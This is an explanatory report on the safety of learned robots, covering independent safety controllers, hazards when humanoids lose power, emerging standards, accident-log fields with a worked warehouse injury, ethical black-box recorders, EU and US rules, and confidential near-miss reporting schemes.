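False alarms are another drawback. WAtcher's safeguard stepped in unnecessarily in three of 60 hazard-free layouts, while a simpler depth-based check did so in nine. Uber added the one-second braking delay to its Tempe test car because it feared false alarms, so a safeguard that interrupts too often may not stay in daily use.

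A separate controller could catch some of the failures in the accident records, but not all of them.

| Recorded failure | What the controller could do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Motion resumes with a person exposed | Block a restart until sensors find the whole area empty | Someone in a blind spot |
| Person missed or misclassified | Stop for any nearby object without identifying it | Someone its own sensors do not detect |
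| Harm continues after contact | Stop the push at a force or time limit | A person still trapped by the stopped robot |
| Confusion over control | Accept commands from only one device | A wrong command from that device |
| Safeguard defeated or badly placed | Stop if a safeguard is disconnected | A gap in a fence or a badly chosen limit |
| Physical component failure | Detect some faults, such as sensors that disagree | A gripper that suddenly drops its load |
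| One software fault in many machines | Limit the speed and reach of a faulty movement | A harmful action within the limits |

The last row is especially important for learned robots. The arm that picked up a knife could have done so slowly, gently and inside its permitted space. Limits on speed and force would not have stopped it, because the danger came from the choice of object.

A safeguard's corrections can also disrupt the learned policy. *VLSA* found that steering around an obstacle sometimes took the arm to positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones. The policy could then behave erratically and fail to recover. The safety controller therefore has to keep working after the first correction, when the robot may be less predictable.

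### Why can stopping a legged robot be dangerous?

Cutting the power to a robot arm with brakes normally leaves it where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres. The energy released is:

60 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 410 joules

That is more than 270 times the energy of the moving cobot in the earlier collision example. A person underneath would absorb only part of it, but the fall could still hurt them much more than the movement that prompted the stop.

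It might be safer to freeze the arms while the legs keep balancing, or to make the robot kneel before its power goes off. Both options need working motors and balance software, which may be what has failed. Designers can avoid much of the problem by mounting the robot's upper body on a wide wheeled base, but the robot then cannot climb stairs. Otherwise, the simplest protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls.

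### Standards for humanoid robots

No finished international safety standard covers factory humanoids. According to a proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, the industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of moving around, and the personal care robot standard does not apply to industrial sites.

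The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels. Novanta, a parts supplier involved in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. ISO had a committee draft under review in June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026 and excludes some hazardous jobs, such as handling molten metal.

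Homes and public places need different rules from factories because the people there are untrained and include children. ISO's 2025 industrial robot standard excludes places open to the public, so neither it nor the planned standard for factory humanoids would cover the amusement park in Xinjiang. ISO is also revising its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks but includes no limits or test methods. A manufacturer could therefore assess the risk of a kick but would have no standard maximum force to test it against.

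RobotToday's *Standards and Regulations* describes China as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids. According to the site, the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American practice certifies the workplace application. Testing the robot makes sense for a machine that may go anywhere, but the same model can be safe in one room and dangerous in another, so a certificate would not replace an assessment of where people use it.

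## What would a useful accident report on a learned robot contain?

A useful report would show whether the robot failed to detect the person, detected them but moved dangerously anyway, or received an order to stop and kept going. All three can cause the same injury, but each needs a different repair. No US federal rule requires the owner of a factory robot to keep the data needed to distinguish them, and the European Union's first logging requirements for machinery don't take effect until January 2027.

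### What an investigator needs to know

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robot Accident Investigation* that investigators in aviation, rail and healthcare ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it in future. With a learned robot, why it happened is the hardest question to answer, because the investigator can't find the reason for the movement in a written program. The investigator has to find out which model the robot was running, what its task was, what its sensors detected, which movement it selected, and whether its motors and safeguards responded correctly. The robot must record most of this at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

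| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Hardware and model version | To rerun the right model and find other robots with the same fault |
| Date and content of the last update | To check whether the behaviour began with a software change |
| Instruction given | To tell whether the robot was doing the task that someone requested |
| Operating mode | To tell whether the robot was in production, under manual control or waiting to restart |
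| Sensor data before and after contact | To see what was near the robot, and whether it kept pushing or moved off |
| People detected, with confidence scores | To tell a person the robot missed from one it detected but did not avoid |
| Commanded and actual motion | To separate a bad command from a motor or brake that did not obey |
| Safety-controller state | To see whether it ordered a stop, and whether anyone had changed its limits |
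| Human interventions | To find resets, remote commands and emergency stops |
| Exposure hours near people | To calculate an injury rate for each software version |

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that indicates how strongly the software favours the answer "person". Some robots don't have one because their models turn camera images directly into movements without listing the people nearby. The investigator would then have to rely on the images and on any separate safety sensors.

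A version number may not be precise enough either, since someone could change a file without changing the number. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, also saves a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes after even a small edit. It saves the random seeds too, which help to repeat a run exactly.

Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends logging versions, observations, proposed and executed actions, and interventions, all with synchronised clocks. Without synchronised clocks, an investigator might not know whether a stop order came before or after the impact. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which is mainly about software agents, adds access to the system itself. An investigator with the images but not the model could not test how the model responds to the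 worker in them.

### A worked example

Suppose that a warehouse uses mobile manipulators, which are robot arms on wheeled bases, to move boxes from a conveyor to carts. A trained model chooses the movements. A separate safety controller should stop the arm if a scanner detects anything too close. A box jams, a worker bends down to free it, and the arm breaks her forearm. The hospital admits her, so her employer has to send OSHA a report. It might read:

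> An employee was clearing a jam on a conveyor when a robot struck her arm. She went to hospital with a broken forearm and stayed overnight.

The Ohio compensation narratives that Suresh and colleagues read are about as short. Nothing in this one shows that the robot had wheels or that a trained model controlled it.

The fuller record starts with background. The robot was running version 4.2 of its model, which the company had installed nine days earlier. It was in automatic mode, with an instruction to clear lane 3. Workers had cleared 900 jams beside these robots with the previous version and 48 since the update, and this was the first injury. The log then gives the sequence of events.

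| Time from contact | Entry |
|---|---|
| −52.0 s | A box jams. The robot stops and calls for help, with its motors still on |
| −20.0 s | The detector finds a person, with confidence 0.94. The robot waits |
| −3.1 s | Confidence falls to 0.31, below the threshold of 0.60. The detector removes the person from its list |
| −1.4 s | The box comes free. The model commands the arm to pick it up |
| −0.9 s | The scanner detects an object in the stop zone. The safety controller orders a stop |
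| 0 s | The arm hits the worker at 0.7 m/s, the speed it had when the stop order came |
| +0.2 s | The arm stops because the load on its motors is too high |
| +6.0 s | A colleague presses the emergency stop |

The saved images show the worker bending down behind a side panel at −3.1 seconds. Her back and one arm were still visible, so this was a missed detection.

The arm also failed to stop within the 0.3 seconds given in its specification. Braking evenly from 0.7 metres per second within that time, it would have moved about 10 centimetres after the stop command and halted roughly half a metre short of her. Instead, it moved 63 centimetres at full speed.

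It is harder to tell whether the model also chose a bad action. The investigators load version 4.2 and run it 200 times on the saved data, with different random numbers each time. It commands the same movement in 196 runs. They then put the worker back on the list of detected people and run it 200 more times, and it waits every time. The dangerous command therefore depended on the missed detection. The model might still sometimes fail to wait for people it has detected, because zero failures in 200 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

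Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis for robot accidents. Investigators link events into a chain and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

| Failure | What the log would show | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The images contain a person, but the detector's list does not | Add a camera, or train the detector on people who are bending or partly hidden |
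| Bad action | The list contains the person, but the model moves the arm toward them anyway | Retrain the model, or block movement while anyone is on the list |
| Failed stop | The safety controller orders a stop, but the joints keep moving | Repair the brake or wiring, and check every robot with the same part |

With only the two-sentence report, the company might retrain the detector and leave the same faulty stop in its other robots.

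Based on the exposure figures, if the update made no difference to the risk, there was only about a 5% chance (48 in 948) that a single injury would happen after it. That is a reason to examine version 4.2 closely, but one injury is weak evidence.

The log cannot show why the worker did not use lockout. Interviews might reveal that she had no lock of her own, or that supervisors discouraged delays. If each lockout took five minutes, locking out for all 48 jams would have taken four hours over nine days, so the company should probably also find out why the boxes keep jamming.

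### Could an existing recorder produce this?

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. A modern one records more than 1,000 measurements and keeps the latest 17 to 25 hours in a unit that can survive a crash. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that a recorder's value also depends on who controls it. The manufacturer seals the recorder and an independent investigator opens it, so nobody has to rely on the airline's account of what it contains. If a robot's owner keeps the log on its own computers, investigators have to trust the owner.

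Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study robot ethics, proposed in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical not to have one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The recorder stores one entry that identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and another that summarises the memory's contents. The remaining entries hold operating data, such as motor commands, actual positions, camera images, user commands and the robot's decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

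The draft would need changes for a fast learned robot. It suggests recording data from the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or less often. In the worked example, the detector stopped detecting the worker 3.1 seconds before the impact, so the recorder would have saved one or two sets of readings from that period and perhaps no picture. Most operating fields, including camera images and motor positions, are also optional.

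The draft also has a field for the reason behind each decision. A robot with written rules can enter "obstacle detected", but a trained model's decision may have no such reason. Developers could have a language model write an explanation, but it might sound convincing without giving the real cause. The saved inputs are more useful because investigators can test them.

Faster recording is already practical in research. *LEAF* (2026) released almost 90 hours of simulated robot data, with two camera views, the arm's position and the executed command saved 20 times a second. The logs in *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) are detailed enough to replay a real assembly robot's actions in a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. They also record whether the conditions for starting and finishing each action were met. *A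 System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends full recordings because engineers supervising a live robot are too busy to notice everything that goes wrong.

Cars have two kinds of recorder under United Nations rules, which many countries outside the US apply. Under UN Regulation 160, an event data recorder saves speed, braking and similar data from about the last five seconds before a crash, along with the force of the impact. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate data storage system that mainly records whether the car or the driver was in control. This recorder has room for about 2,500 entries and logs when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre.

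Neither rule requires the car to save camera images or its predictions for other road users. In the Tempe crash, these recorders could have shown that the automated system was on and that the car barely slowed, but not that the software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg. Investigators learned that from Uber's own logs.

### Testing a recorder with a staged accident

Researchers have tested the ethical black box by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe one staged accident in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. An actor playing a warehouse worker, Paul, wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. In the story, Paul scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul later went back to work without a supervisor, and a box fell on his face.

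Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the people involved and read the log, which contained 12 values for each second. All 12 dropped to zero when the box fell, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power.

The investigators could not be sure what happened in the scuffle because an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from saving data from the muscle sensors. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not used the frame to push Mike. The investigators recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors. A recorder should also check that every input is arriving, because otherwise nobody may notice a gap until after an accident.

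This was a fairly easy test, because a total power loss is one of the clearest faults a log can show. In a real accident, investigators would also have to rule out a failure of the recorder, which received its data over Bluetooth. A staged accident in which a learned model made a bad decision would be a better test of the fields listed above.

### Which laws would reach a factory robot?

Most of the laws on accidents and software changes in learned machines do not apply to factory and warehouse robots.

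| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach a factory or warehouse robot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious-incident reports | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Not directly; similar machinery rules are due by August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation: logging | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, for new machines |
| UK inspectors for automated vehicles | In a 2024 Act that is not yet fully in force | No, only authorised vehicles on roads and in public places |
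| FDA plans for changes to learning devices | In use | No, only medical devices |
| UN vehicle recorders | In use | No, only road vehicles |
| OSHA Severe Injury Reports | In use | Yes, but they require no robot data |

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the AI system, to report a serious incident once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone dies, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). If the business using the system cannot reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, it must report the incident itself, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as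 an early warning system for harmful patterns.

Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. This rule would be useful for robots, since an automatic overnight update could replace the model that caused an accident.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define these systems do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It also moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act to which Article 73 applies. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

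Ståhl and Romani (2026), of the European Trade Union Confederation, criticise this change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They fear that the replacement rules will be weaker. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, presents the aim as moving the duties rather than removing them, but agrees that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Workers lost a future protection, because the AI Act's high-risk duties for machinery had not started when the law changed.

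It is also unclear which learned robots the new rules will cover. The amended AI Act defines a safety component partly by its purpose, and the regulation's introduction excludes AI intended solely for automation or better performance. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A model that moves a robot arm but has no official safety role might or might not count as a safety component.

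Annex III of the Machinery Regulation already contains some logging requirements. A machine must be able to keep a record of interventions in its software and of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines designed to operate with some autonomy must also be able to record how their safety software makes decisions and keep that data for one year.

These requirements would cover part of the worked example. The log should include the safety software's stop order, but it might not include the camera images or the model's command to pick up the box, because a separate controller handled safety. The regulation also limits the logs' purpose to proving to a national authority that the machine complies. It does not make them public accident reports or give an injured worker direct access to them.

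British and American rules for other machines are still useful models. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. The FDA can approve some changes to a learning medical device in advance if the manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes, how it will test them and what risks they bring. A similar plan for a warehouse robot would show an investigator what the last update was supposed to change.

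### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies may object that a full log would help their competitors. Competitors could learn little from the basic facts, as with crash reports, but the model and large amounts of sensor data are more sensitive. An independent investigator could examine these privately and publish only the findings.

Software can also let a company release selected log entries and prove that nobody has altered them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes such a log for AI software agents. The draft ethical black box uses a simple checksum, which detects accidental damage but not changes made by someone who then recalculates the checksum. Even with the newer system, somebody who controls the computer could delete the end of the log, which may contain the accident, so the robot should keep sending copies to a second location.

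Worker surveillance is a more serious objection. A robot that records its surroundings all day also records who works slowly, who talks to whom and who takes long breaks. Blurring faces or removing names may not be enough, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. It would be safer to delete images after a minute or so unless there is a contact, a failed stop or a similar event. Employers should also have to agree not to use the recordings to discipline workers or measure their productivity.

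A short recording also takes little storage. The two 256-by-256-pixel camera views in *LEAF* produce about 7.9 megabytes a second without compression. One minute takes about 470 megabytes, while an eight-hour shift would take about 226 gigabytes. Sharper cameras would need more space, though compression would offset much of that. The arm's positions and commands take up far less, so a robot could keep those for the whole shift.

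The reports need not cost much either. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* estimates that a crash report takes two hours at an average labour cost of about $126 an hour, or roughly $250. OSHA's Severe Injury Reports contain about ten robot accidents a year, so the same paperwork for all of them would cost about $2,500 a year nationally. Even if employers now fail to report most accidents, reporting them all would still cost little. The main costs would be fitting recorders to older robots and paying experts to investigate the worst accidents.

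### Learning from accidents without hiding the evidence

A company may worry that its log will help an injured worker sue. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record that would serve both investigators trying to prevent accidents and courts deciding who pays. Winfield and colleagues favour aviation's approach, which separates safety investigations from questions of blame. They note that EU law restricts other uses of information from air accident investigations so that people can speak openly.

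Both positions have a drawback. A mechanic who expects a lawsuit may not admit to skipping a test. But if the law kept the robot's log out of court as well, an injured worker could lose the best evidence of a faulty brake.

A reasonable compromise is to protect what people tell investigators while letting courts obtain the machine's data. US law already does something similar with transport accidents. People suing for damages cannot use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board as evidence, but they can use much of the factual information its investigators collect. Giving courts access to a robot's log would not change what the robot records, although it would give the owner more reason to tamper with the log.

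### Which near misses are worth reporting?

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contact and "unsafe successes", in which the robot finishes a task in a dangerous way. Recording all of these is sensible, but only some need a report. Normal safety stops, for example, are too common to report one by one.

A tiered system could work as follows.

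| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Death, amputation or hospital admission | Reports within days and gives an independent investigator the full log |
| Other injury, or a failed safety stop even if nobody is hurt | Sends a standard form every month and keeps the log |
| Unusually close pass or repeated unexpected stops | Investigates locally and reports any pattern |
| Normal safety stop | Only counts it |

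The failed stop in the worked example would belong in the second row even if the arm had missed the worker. Under this rule, the company might have found the fault before anyone was hurt.

The lower tiers can become large, as they have in hospitals. Winfield and colleagues report that England's health service receives more than two million incident reports a year, of which about 50,000 involve moderate harm or worse. National investigators could not examine them all. Hospitals and airlines do most investigations themselves, often in days or weeks.

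### Do confidential schemes work?

The best-known model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

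The aviation reporting system began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. People have sent more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that they will describe their mistakes if they have protection and a reason to report.

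It is harder to show that such schemes prevent injuries. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too. The reports are voluntary, so a rise in their number could mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Ranney and Raslear (2012), in *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm*, found that derailments fell at one US rail site that had joined a confidential reporting scheme, though other changes at the site could explain the fall. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed studies of incident reporting in hospitals and found that it can change how hospitals work, but there was little evidence that patients fare better as a result. A scheme can collect reports and still achieve little if nobody has the time or authority to act on them.

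The railway scheme is probably a better model for factories than the aviation one. A pilot who makes a mistake fears losing a licence, a threat the regulator can remove, but a factory worker who enters a robot cell without lockout is more likely to fear the employer. In the rail scheme, agreements between railways, unions and the regulator protect people from discipline when they report. The Nebraska meat-packing plant, with its dismissal policy, would have needed an agreement like this.

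Robots could also report some near misses without a worker having to come forward. A log can record that an arm passed five centimetres from someone's head at full speed. But the time and place may identify the worker, who therefore needs the same protection from discipline as someone who reports voluntarily. The worker's account is still necessary, because the robot's data cannot show why the person was there.

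Serious accidents need investigators who do not work for the robot's owner or manufacturer. In US factories, NIOSH's fatality investigation programme comes closest to providing them, but it concentrates on deaths and depends on employers' cooperation. To investigate a learned robot properly, the programme would need the legal power to preserve the model and obtain the log, as well as engineers who could run the model.
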